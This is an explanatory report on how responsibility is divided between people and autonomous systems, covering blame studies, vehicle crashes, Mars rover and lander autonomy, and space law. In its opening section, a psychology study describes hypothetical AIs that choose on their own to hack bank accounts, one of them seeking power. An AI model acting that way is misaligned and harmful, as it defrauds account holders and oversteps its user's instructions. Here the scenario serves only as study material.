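In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. In five online studies, people in the UK and US read about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In the low-agency version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking the accounts. In the medium-agency version, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. In the high-agency version, the AI also sets the goal, because it is seeking power.

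The second study recruited 159 people to compare the three versions. These are their average ratings out of 100:

| AI's agency | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Medium | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| High | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People shifted most of the blame to the AI once it chose the method. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how far they saw it as the cause. If people judge rovers the same way, a driver who orders a rover across a particular slope will get more blame for a slide than one who names a destination and lets the software pick the route.

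In these stories the AI often got more blame than the human, while in Awad and Levine's it got less. One explanation is that Awad and Levine's human drivers failed in a duty, whereas a user who asks an AI to make money has done nothing obviously wrong. People may blame a machine more readily for a bad choice it made alone than for one a human should have stopped.

People also hold humans to a higher standard for the same conduct. In the third study, an AI asked a human to make money, and the human chose to hack the banks. The human received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice when the roles were reversed. The AI that gave the innocent instruction received 26, compared with 50 for the human who had given it.

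The fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks or run no safety tests. The developer's average rating as a cause was 78 in the first case and 82 in the second. When the user had only asked for money, adding the developer significantly lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. A driver might therefore get less blame for a rover's slide if people also hear about the manager who cleared the software.

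In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28 with this description, although the user did the same thing in both cases. The researchers recruited the two groups separately, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. An accident report that lists several software components could still make a driver look less responsible than a report that mentions only "the rover".

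### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

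Douer and Meyer point out that designers often keep a human in a system to handle unexpected events, including some that no human could handle. When one of those events happens, the human is an obvious person to blame.

Some operators who get blamed had plenty of control and used it badly, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. To tell whether an operator was in one, we need to know what they could see and do.

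### The collision at Mir

On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, the commander of the Russian space station Mir, tried to dock an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control. He was inside the station, so signal delay was not a problem. He used two hand controllers and a screen showing the view from a camera on the Progress.

The test was meant to find out whether crews could dock cargo ships without the expensive automatic system. The radar that normally measured the ship's distance and speed was off, so Tsibliyev had to judge both from the size of the station on his screen, where it appeared against the Earth's clouds. The other two crew members looked for the ship through the windows, hoping to measure its distance with a handheld device, but they did not see it until it was very close. Tsibliyev braked too late. The Progress hit and punctured the station's Spektr module, and air began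 to leak out. The crew survived by sealing off the module.

Russian officials publicly blamed the crew. After returning to Earth, Tsibliyev complained that they were looking for a scapegoat.

Stephen Ellis, a human-factors researcher at NASA, analysed the accident in *Collision in Space* (2000). He agreed that piloting errors were the immediate cause, but put them at the end of a chain of events. NASA had already identified stress, fatigue and lack of sleep as contributing factors. Ellis also pointed to the practice of giving crews difficult tasks when their training is out of date.

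The Mir case only partly fits Elish's idea of a person taking the blame for a machine they could not influence, because Tsibliyev had direct control of the ship and made mistakes. But other people had chosen to run the test without radar and with a pilot who was tired and out of practice. Blaming the crew drew attention away from those decisions, which had made a piloting error much more likely.

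### A test car in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement each time. It detected the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then waited for one second because Uber had added a delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. The operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also turned off the manufacturer's emergency braking.

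Nobody could have responded to that alert in time. But the operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for how it assessed risks and supervised operators, and for failing to guard against complacency. According to CollisionWeek, the NTSB found that an "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to the crash and called for a federal review of test cars before they use public roads.

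A county prosecutor decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation.

The operator had real control and neglected a clear duty, so some blame seems fair. However, only the person nearest the crash received a criminal penalty, although investigators had found serious failures throughout the company. In that respect, Tempe is closer to a moral crumple zone than Mir is.

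### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records the facts both sides agreed on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 while the software kept steering, which is shared control in the narrow sense.

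McGee then dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked SUV, but did not sound a warning or brake. It ran through the junction and hit the SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The evidence against McGee was strong. He told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", accepted that watching the road was the driver's job, and agreed that the junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, an attentive driver would have had about 11 seconds to react.

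There was also evidence against Tesla. The company instructed drivers in its manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them use it on roads like this one. In three months, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict it. McGee also testified to believing that the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

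Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial because McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make McGee solely responsible. The victims' side argued that the car should also have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

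In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The Express Tribune (2025) reports that the jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant, so the verdict did not require McGee to pay the rest. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

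Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they don't have to match the percentages of fault. Tesla's were nearly five times its share of the compensation. Tesla (2025) argued that Florida law limits them to three times that share, or about $128 million, and that McGee alone caused the injuries. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

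Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supporting Tesla, the Chamber argues that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also warns that punishing a company for leaving out extra safety features will discourage others from introducing any.

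The jury gave the human the larger share, as Awad and Levine's experiments would suggest, but it was not lenient with the manufacturer. The result also depended on who was suing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). An injured driver who sued and was assigned the same share of fault would have received nothing in most US states.

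### Why the answers differ

Safety investigators want to prevent the next accident. They can name every cause they find, including a missing rule or a bad shift pattern, without deciding who should pay or go to prison. In Tempe, this let the NTSB criticise the operator, Uber and the state of Arizona in the same report.

A criminal court decides whether a defendant committed a specific offence, which in the US the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The court can't assign the defendant a percentage of guilt. The Tempe operator pleaded guilty, which ended the case without a trial, so no jury decided how far Uber's failures explained what the operator did.

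A civil jury usually decides what is more likely than not, and in many places it can divide fault among several parties. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that a manager ignored a failed test before a rover crashed. Investigators could recommend a better testing procedure and a civil jury could find the manager negligent, but a criminal jury should acquit.

People, investigators and courts may not see the same evidence. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which helps keep safety investigations separate from disputes over money. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) summarises an order that applied this rule to NTSB reports on other Tesla crashes, including their factual sections. The judge allowed 211 accident reports from the national road-safety regulator, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a possible danger.

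### Records that can settle an argument

Investigators and courts all need a reliable account of what the human and the machine did. The cases suggest what a system should record.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Who set the speed and direction | McGee's foot set the speed while the software steered. |
| Displays | What the operator could have known | Tsibliyev's screen showed the station, but the radar was not measuring the distance. |
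| Alerts | Whether a warning came in time | The Tempe operator had 0.2 seconds. |
| Versions and settings | What the system could do that day | Uber had turned off the manufacturer's emergency braking. |
| Authority | Who was in command, and when that changed | The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the Tesla's emergency braking. |
| Earlier tests and warnings | What the organisation knew | Tesla had recorded McGee's 23 strikeouts. |

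Investigators need all of these, as well as records of training, staffing and near misses. A criminal court mainly needs the displays, alerts and commands that show what the defendant knew and could have done, along with proof that nobody has altered them. Earlier tests and software versions can be as important to a civil jury as the last few seconds. Florida courts assess a design by the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, so the test and software records need dates.

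Small details can change how blame is divided. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas crash in which the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. McGee had pressed the accelerator no more than 20% of the way, and both sides agreed that Autopilot had stayed on to some degree. The two cases would look the same in a log that recorded only "accelerator pressed".

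Even an agreed record can contain contradictions. One footnote in the Benavides order describes a visual alert when Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash. According to another, McGee received no alerts in the last 66 seconds. The alert probably wouldn't have saved anyone, since McGee was looking for the phone, but the discrepancy matters for deciding who was in control at the moment of impact.

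Communication delay also makes blame harder to assign in remote operations, because the operator sees an event after it happens and the machine receives the operator's response later still. Suppose a lunar rover with an 8-second round-trip delay starts to slip at noon. The picture reaches the driver 4 seconds later, the driver presses stop 1 second after that, and the command takes another 4 seconds to arrive. The rover's log shows a stop command 9 seconds after the slip, which makes the driver look inattentive, but the control room's log shows that the driver reacted in 1 second. Investigators need both logs, with synchronised clocks, and a copy of what was on the driver's screen.

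Who keeps the logs also matters, since the company that holds them may be the one on trial. In the Benavides case, the two sides disputed Tesla's handling of crash data. Tesla said its failure to produce some of the evidence earlier was a mistake and not deliberate, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). A rover's operator could avoid a similar dispute by automatically sending a copy of both logs to an independent body.

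## How do missions to the Moon and Mars divide decisions today?

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021 to look for signs of ancient life and collect rock samples. On 19 June 2025 it drove 411.7 metres, a record for one day on Mars. People on Earth had decided where it should go and which areas it should avoid. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that software on the rover then chose the path for 403 of those metres.

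### Five layers of decisions

JPL, the NASA laboratory that runs the rover, published an example day that includes a command upload, some science, a drive, pictures of the new surroundings, a radio pass and periods of sleep. Decisions about such a day pass through five layers.

Scientists choose the goals, such as a rock to study, and engineers check the risks. In July 2025 the scientists wanted to grind a patch on a small rock that the engineers thought would probably turn under the drill. The engineers decided that this could interrupt the work but would not damage the rover, so they let the scientists go ahead. The rock did move and the software stopped the arm, but the drill had already ground deep enough for the instruments to use the patch.

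Engineers called rover planners lay out a route as a chain of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They mark keep-out zones and set limits on how far the rover may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. The team simulates the whole plan before sending it. This daily planning takes an average of 6.5 hours, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025).

The other three layers are on the rover. A program called the Onboard Planner decides when each activity starts and when the rover heats its motors or sleeps. During a drive, AutoNav, the self-driving software, maps the ground ahead with a pair of cameras and picks a path between the waypoints. Fault protection stops an activity if something goes wrong, such as the wheels slipping too much. After a serious fault, the rover goes into safe mode and waits for help.

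| Layer | What it decides | Who can stop or change it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Targets and measurements | Engineers can reject a risky target before the upload. |
| Rover planners | Waypoints, keep-out zones and limits | The team can change the plan after simulating it, before the upload. |
| Onboard Planner | Start times, heating and sleep | People set the permitted times in advance. Fault protection can interrupt during the day. |
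| AutoNav | The path between waypoints | Rover planners can forbid areas in advance or switch AutoNav off for part of a drive. Fault protection can stop the drive. |
| Fault protection | Whether to stop | Rover planners can change some checks in advance, and they decide how to resume after a stop. |

People are in the loop until they upload the rover's commands. After that, they are not even on the loop (able to supervise and intervene) for most decisions, because the rover has already made each turn by the time its pictures arrive.

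### What happens on a real slope

Perseverance has faced much the same choice as the imaginary rover at the foot of its slope. In autumn 2024 it began climbing out of Jezero Crater up a 15-to-20-degree hillside. The soil looked harmless and resembled ground rovers had crossed before, but it gave the wheels very little grip. The software stopped many drives, even after planners had raised the limits on wheel slip.

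The planners noticed rocks poking through on the northern side of the hill and thought the ground there might be less slippery. They drove the rover there across the slope, sometimes backwards, and it eventually reached the top. At another site, the wheels slipped by more than 94% on slopes of about 20 degrees, and the scientists gave up on the bedrock they had wanted to reach.

In both places the rover made the urgent decision, which was to stop, and people spent the following days working out what to do.

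People sometimes overrule the rover's safety checks too, but they have to do it in advance. Perseverance measures slip by tracking features in pictures of the ground. In late 2024 it reached ground so featureless that the tracking kept failing, and fault protection halted two drives. For the next drive, the planners turned off the usual response and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover's design would let it free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. They had good reason to override the check, because they also knew the soil had been firm, which the check did not take into account. Tracking failures continued for the first 26 metres and then stopped.

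### A schedule that changes during the day

For the first two and a half years of Perseverance's mission, people on Earth fixed the time of every activity and allowed extra time in case something ran late. If an activity needed 40 minutes and had a 60-minute slot, the rover would spend the last 20 minutes awake but idle. This wasted energy, which is scarce because the rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies, and the generator gets weaker every year.

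On 5 October 2023 the mission began using the Onboard Planner, which Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, describe as AI software that makes on-the-spot adjustments. People now give each activity a range of permitted times and any conditions it depends on. The planner turns these into a schedule and revises it when one of the following happens:

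- a new plan takes effect;
- the rover wakes up;
- an activity fails, or the software vetoes or aborts it;
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set margin;
- a timer runs out, about once an hour while the rover is awake.

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 scheduling runs a day, averaging about 16. Between runs, a simpler program checks once a second whether it can start the next activity early or has to delay it.

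The planner does not backtrack, meaning it does not move a scheduled activity to make room for another. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) calls it a "priority-first" scheduler because it places the most important activities first.

Suppose a high-priority photograph can be taken at any time between noon and 2 p.m., but a less important weather measurement can be made only at noon. Both need the same mast. The planner schedules the photograph for noon and leaves out the weather measurement. A scheduler that backtracked could move the photograph to 12:30 and fit both in. Operators can get the same result by setting 12:30 as the earliest time for the photograph, but they have to anticipate the conflict.

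This limitation comes from the rover's computer. A modern phone has about 50 times its processing power, and the planner has to share the computer with software that keeps the rover safe. The engineers wanted each scheduling run to take less than 30 seconds. The planner can't change the next part of the schedule while it is calculating, so a slow run would waste some of the time the planner was meant to save. Even without backtracking, the engineers' estimate of the work includes a term that grows with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities could require up to eight times as much calculation. The simpler method also made it possible to prove that every run would finish.

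### Functions that stayed switched off

Waldram lists planner functions that the team never switched on and does not intend to. They include making the best use of the available data volume, lengthening activities to fill spare time, aiming for a preferred start time and pausing work for a radio pass. The reasons varied, but in each case the team decided that the benefit did not justify the extra testing and new procedures.

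The team also limits how far the rover's day can depart from the plan. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explains that operators will not plan a drive and find out the next day that the rover drilled a rock instead. The planner can change the timing and some of the order, and drop activities that no longer fit, but it can't give the day a different purpose.

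These restrictions make the planner easier to check. The engineers now simulate only the most likely version of a day, although they originally thought they would have to simulate every way it could turn out. They rely on fault protection and other safeguards for the rest. They accept some risk of problems from an unusual combination of events so that people can finish planning in a working day.

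### How operators came to trust the planner

JPL introduced the planner in stages, through tests on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first test, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. In the second, it handled sleep, waking and heating, still with dummy activities. In the third, it ran a full day of real work.

When regular use began that October, the planner could change start times but had to keep activities in the order people had chosen. The mission later let it change the order, extend drives and add optional activities if there was enough time and power. More than 150 staff had taken a course with over ten hours of material, and a specialist in the planner joined the daily planning team for about six months.

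The engineers also had to reassure the scientists that the planner would change only the timing of their activities, within limits the scientists set. Perseverance collected a rock sample under the planner's control about a week after regular use began, though some people had expected the planner to be too risky for sampling.

The team agreed to consider going back to the old method if planning shifts repeatedly took eight hours or more, or if too many temporary workarounds built up. They were especially nervous about heating, and would probably switch back at the slightest sign of a problem with it. Operators still use the old method in safe mode, during some software updates, and when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, but no fault in the planner has forced them to return to it.

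Testing helped make this possible. Reich and Chien count 59 problem reports from tests of the planner and only 6 from its operation on Mars up to early 2025. Waldram counts 25 incidents in roughly the same period, but includes anything connected with the new way of working, such as mistakes in the software on Earth.

Part of building trust was teaching operators what the planner does badly. About nine times out of ten, it starts an activity as early as allowed, even if that uses more energy, while a person might expect it to wait for the warmest part of the day to save heating. Hazelrig and colleagues trained operators to expect the early starts and gave them tools on Earth for choosing more efficient time ranges.

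Other behaviour is harder to anticipate because the engineers built in workarounds for the rover's heating system and hid them from users. As a result, the rover sometimes seems to defy the laws of physics. Hiding the details reduces everyday work, but it may make faults harder to diagnose because operators can see only part of the system, as happened to the pilot in the Nogales crash.

### Did it make the rover more productive?

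The planner increased the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to a paper reported in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives earlier figures for activities that operators mark as optional, which the rover does only if it has time and energy to spare. Over more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96% of these, which raised the total number of activities by about 7.7%. Chien calls this analysis informal, and it counts activities without considering their scientific value. It also leaves out the benefit Chien considers more valuable, which is that the rover needs fewer days just to recharge its battery and so finishes its main work sooner.

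By 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. One of those plans included collecting a sample called Sapphire Canyon from a rock that people had chosen, so the planner only scheduled the work. The sample may contain signs of ancient microbial life.

### How much of the driving is autonomous?

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance became the vehicle that has driven furthest on another world (NASA, 2026). *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (collectSPACE, 2026) gives the distance as 45.22 kilometres and reports that the rover had used AutoNav to assess the ground for more than 90% of the way, compared with about 5% for the older rovers Spirit and Opportunity.

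Maimone and colleagues also say that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously. But their own breakdown, which runs to December 2025, gives a lower figure for the distance over which the rover chose its path:

| Driving mode | What the rover does | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid all | Steers around hazards and keep-out zones | 75% |
| Guarded | Follows the path from Earth but stops at an obstacle | 0.6% |
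| Unguarded | Follows the path from Earth and ignores its own hazard map | 23% |

The higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground but did not use the map to steer. Three-quarters is the better estimate of how much of the path the rover chose.

That share also depends on how much freedom people give the software. AutoNav was originally allowed to climb slopes of up to 16 degrees, a cautious limit based on how a test version of the Curiosity rover performed in pure sand. For two months in spring 2024, the ground was too steep or too rocky for AutoNav, and people had to plan every drive in detail. Engineers then ran simulations, raised the tilt limit and improved the software.

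Engineers sent the update to Perseverance in August 2025, before they had finished testing some of the improvements. The full-size test rover on Earth couldn't drive normally because they had taken motors from it for another experiment. They kept the features they hadn't finished testing switched off, so Perseverance had them on board but wasn't authorized to use them.

A newer function lets the rover work out where it is by comparing its own pictures with a map made from orbit. Errors in the rover's estimate of its position build up as it drives, so correcting them this way should allow drives of a kilometre or more in a single plan. The function runs on a fast processor with some faulty memory, so the rover repeats the calculation and accepts an answer only when two results agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. In the function's first full use, in February 2026, the first attempt failed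 and the next two gave identical answers. This check protects against random memory errors, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the map or the method, which would affect both results in the same way.

### Two routes planned by Claude

AutoNav sees only the ground near the rover, so people have usually chosen the longer-range route. In December 2025, JPL tested whether AI could do that job as well. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives planned with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

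Claude received pictures from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the ground's slope. It identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* adds that JPL's engineers gave it information from their years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the result in the rover's command language.

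The engineers ran the commands through a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables for its expected position and possible hazards. They also reviewed the route and made a few changes. Ground-level pictures, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route into shorter segments.

JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners and used the same images and data they rely on. Anthropic's more detailed account suggests that this is true only of the first draft. The engineers corrected it using pictures that Claude didn't have.

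Perseverance still chose its exact path. JPL's map of the second drive has separate lines for the planned and actual routes, and an animation shows several possible paths ahead of the rover as it moves. The rover averaged about 98 metres an hour over the two-and-a-half-hour drive, close to its average of 93 when it steers itself.

Claude took over interpreting the view from orbit and deciding where to place the waypoints. People still set the task, prepared the information, and corrected and approved the route, while AutoNav and fault protection worked as usual.

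The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve the time it takes to plan a route. Two successful drives can't show how often such routes would contain a serious mistake, especially since people checked and edited the routes first. The time saved would also depend on how carefully people kept checking. The team lost 25 members between September 2024 and December 2025 and had money to replace only 40% of them. Faster planning would help a smaller team, but if its members also had less time to review each route, they might miss hazards such as sand ripples.

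### Landing on the Moon

A rover can stop and wait for advice, but a lander coming down on its engines has only minutes of fuel. Someone on board or software has to make the decisions during the descent.

On 20 July 1969, Apollo 11's computer was guiding the lunar module towards a crater surrounded by boulders. Neil Armstrong, the commander, saw the boulders through the window. Roughly 150 metres above the surface, he took over the steering, flew past them and landed on smoother ground with less than a minute of fuel left.

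Armstrong shared control of the landing with the computer. He tilted the craft with a hand controller and set its rate of descent with a switch, and the computer adjusted the engine and fired the thrusters to carry out those commands. He took over the choice of where to land, which depended on what he could see, and left the rapid adjustments to the computer, which was better at them. He could also see the ground without the delay that a pilot on Earth would have had.

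An uncrewed lander has to control its own descent. The Japanese company ispace tried to land one on the Moon in April 2023. As the lander passed over the edge of a crater, the ground below it dropped by about 3 kilometres, and its radar correctly measured the sudden increase in height. The software was designed to ignore readings that differed too much from its own estimate, in case a sensor was broken, so it rejected the correct readings. The lander then descended as if it were close to the ground, though it was still about 5 kilometres up, until it ran out of fuel and fell.

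In its investigation, ispace traced the failure partly to a human decision to change the landing site after completing the main design review in 2021. The company's simulations did not adequately cover the ground on the new approach. The pre-authorised rule for ignoring the sensor was sensible over flat ground but dangerous at the edge of a crater. Nobody on Earth could realistically have corrected it during the descent, so the last good opportunity to do so was when the company chose the new site.

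India's space agency, ISRO, had also lost a lander in 2019. The lander's engines produced more thrust than expected, and the software's limits kept it from correcting errors as fast as they built up. The lander was trying to reach a target area only 500 metres square. For Chandrayaan-3, ISRO asked what could fail and designed the lander to survive it. The engineers widened the software's limits, added fuel and a new speed sensor, strengthened the legs, and enlarged the target area to 4 by 2.4 kilometres, nearly 40 times its previous size.

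Chandrayaan-3 landed successfully on 23 August 2023. Its software flew the descent while controllers watched. Near the end, the software used cameras to look for safe ground. The larger target gave it more freedom to choose where to land, a choice that was part of Armstrong's job on Apollo 11. One success doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, but several of them made the lander better able to recover from unexpected errors.

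NASA still wants crews to be able to take over. Its Orion capsule can fly itself, but the flight plan for Artemis II, a trip around the Moon, called for the four astronauts to steer it by hand towards the rocket's discarded upper stage and back away again. The aim was to learn how the capsule handles before later crews have to dock with other spacecraft. Practising while nothing is wrong also addresses Bainbridge's worry about people who have to take over a machine they rarely control.

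### A mission without ground commands

Chandrayaan-3's controllers gave up control for a few minutes during landing. AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, claims that Autonomy-1 will complete its whole mission after separation from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

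According to Футуро's Ukrainian report *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах*, the spacecraft will use AstroForge's own control software, Solo, and will launch on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova Pathfinder rocket, planned for early 2027. AstroForge's chief executive, Matt Gialich, wrote that Solo would remove the human operator from the control process.

"Without a command" could describe two different arrangements. Operators may be on the loop, able to send commands and so keep a veto but never needing to, or they may be unable to send any commands and so have no veto. Gialich's statement sounds more like the second, but a company could keep an emergency link and hope not to use it. The difference would matter most after a fault the designers had not foreseen. Perseverance's operators deal with such faults by taking back control and planning the next day themselves.

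Even with no link, people would make many of the decisions. They would set the mission's goal, choose what Solo may do to reach it, and decide when they had tested it enough to launch. A successful mission would show that one spacecraft could carry out one set of tasks without help. It would provide less evidence of how such a spacecraft copes with rare faults, because a single flight may not encounter any.

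### What professionals say about giving up control

The engineers that Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed sometimes kept a human role that the system did not need, to build trust or make astronauts feel involved. Perseverance's team was also concerned about trust, but its members described human involvement mainly as a practical need. When Hazelrig and colleagues asked about replacing people with autonomy, one answer was "Have to have someone to put intent into the system." Another was that the aim was to give people better tools so they could do more science.

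Putting intent into the system was difficult. Under the old method, a scientist only had to ask for a measurement at noon. With the planner, the scientist must also specify how early or late the measurement may be, what has to happen first and whether the rover can skip it. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, people usually knew what they wanted, and "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". To give up control over the timing, people had to explain their reasons for it more clearly.

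Teams on earlier rovers were less willing to adopt onboard scheduling. In 2007, engineers proposed giving Spirit and Opportunity software to pick scientific targets and an onboard scheduler, but the mission team approved only the target-picking software. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler but left it out. JPL (2024) explains that Perseverance had to achieve more per day than Curiosity, which gave its team a stronger reason to accept one.

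Some scientists came to like the result. The planner once recorded a film of dust devils two hours early, at a better time to see them, and a scientist responded that "optional" was "our friend".

Hazelrig and colleagues write that experienced operators know how to recover from an ordinary command error, but a scheduler fails in unfamiliar ways, and operators can't always get things back to normal quickly. They say this "sense of helplessness is only tolerated by the weight of benefit". They built the planner and persuaded others to use it, so colleagues who were less keen might describe it differently. But even its supporters wanted to be able to return to the old method, and they agreed on when to do so before they gave the planner control.

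## Whom does space law hold responsible for an autonomous spacecraft?

If an autonomous spacecraft damages another country's satellite, that country can claim compensation from a government, even if a private company owns the spacecraft and software made every decision. The main treaties date from the 1960s and 1970s and do not mention autonomous machines, so lawyers have to work out how they apply.

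Suppose a company operates a space tug near the Moon to move satellites between orbits. The company's home country licensed the mission, and the tug launched from a second country, the host country. The tug's software chooses its path, and the tug can send data to Earth but can't receive commands. It passes too close to a third country's lunar orbiter and breaks one of the orbiter's two solar panels. Can the third country make anyone pay for the damage?

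### What governments owe one another

The most important rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, which the United Nations (2002) reprinted in one volume. They bind only the countries that have joined them, so suppose all three have. Four articles of the Outer Space Treaty matter most for the tug:

- Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. A company's activities need "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate country.
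- Article VII makes a country liable for damage by a space object if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility.
- Article VIII gives the country that registers an object continuing "jurisdiction and control" over it.
- Article IX requires countries to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. A country with reason to believe that a planned activity could cause harmful interference must consult the others first.

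According to the UN's International Law Commission, responsibility arises from an unlawful act, while liability can arise from a lawful one (Chatzipanagiotis, 2020, *Whose Fault Is It?*). The home country could therefore breach Article VI by failing to supervise the company, even if the tug never hit anything. A country that obeyed every rule might still have to pay if its rocket fell on a village in a neighbouring country.

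The treaty doesn't explicitly connect Article VI with Article VII, and *Outer Space Liability for Damages* describes their relationship as unclear. This matters for the tug because the home country is responsible for its company under Article VI but may not be liable under Article VII.

### Damage on Earth and damage in space

Under the Liability Convention, a "launching state" is a country that launches a space object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. An object can have several launching states.

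A launching state has absolute liability for damage on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, so it must pay even if nobody did anything wrong. The main exception is damage that the claimant's side caused intentionally or through gross negligence. If another country's space object is damaged away from the Earth's surface, including on the Moon, a launching state pays only if the damage was due to "its fault or the fault of persons for whom it is responsible". According to Chatzipanagiotis, the rules differ because countries with spacecraft have accepted the dangers of space, while people on the ground had no part in the launch.

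Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, counts only one formal claim under the Convention up to the end of November 2024. The claim arose from the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor and broke up over northern Canada in January 1978, scattering radioactive debris. The clean-up lasted until October and cost Canada about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed only the extra costs of the operation, about 6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

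Li regards the case as a success for the Convention, because the two governments could negotiate the amount without arguing about fault. But the agreement they signed, which appears in UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities*, mentions neither fault nor the Convention. The Soviet Union paid *ex gratia*, meaning without accepting a legal duty to pay. Cosmos 954 also offers almost no guidance on a private tug that damages an orbiter in space, because one country had owned, launched and operated the satellite, and the damage was on Earth.

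### Is the home country a launching state?

The host country is a launching state because the rocket took off from its territory. The home country's status is less certain because its company bought the launch, and the definition refers to "a State" that procures a launch but does not mention companies.

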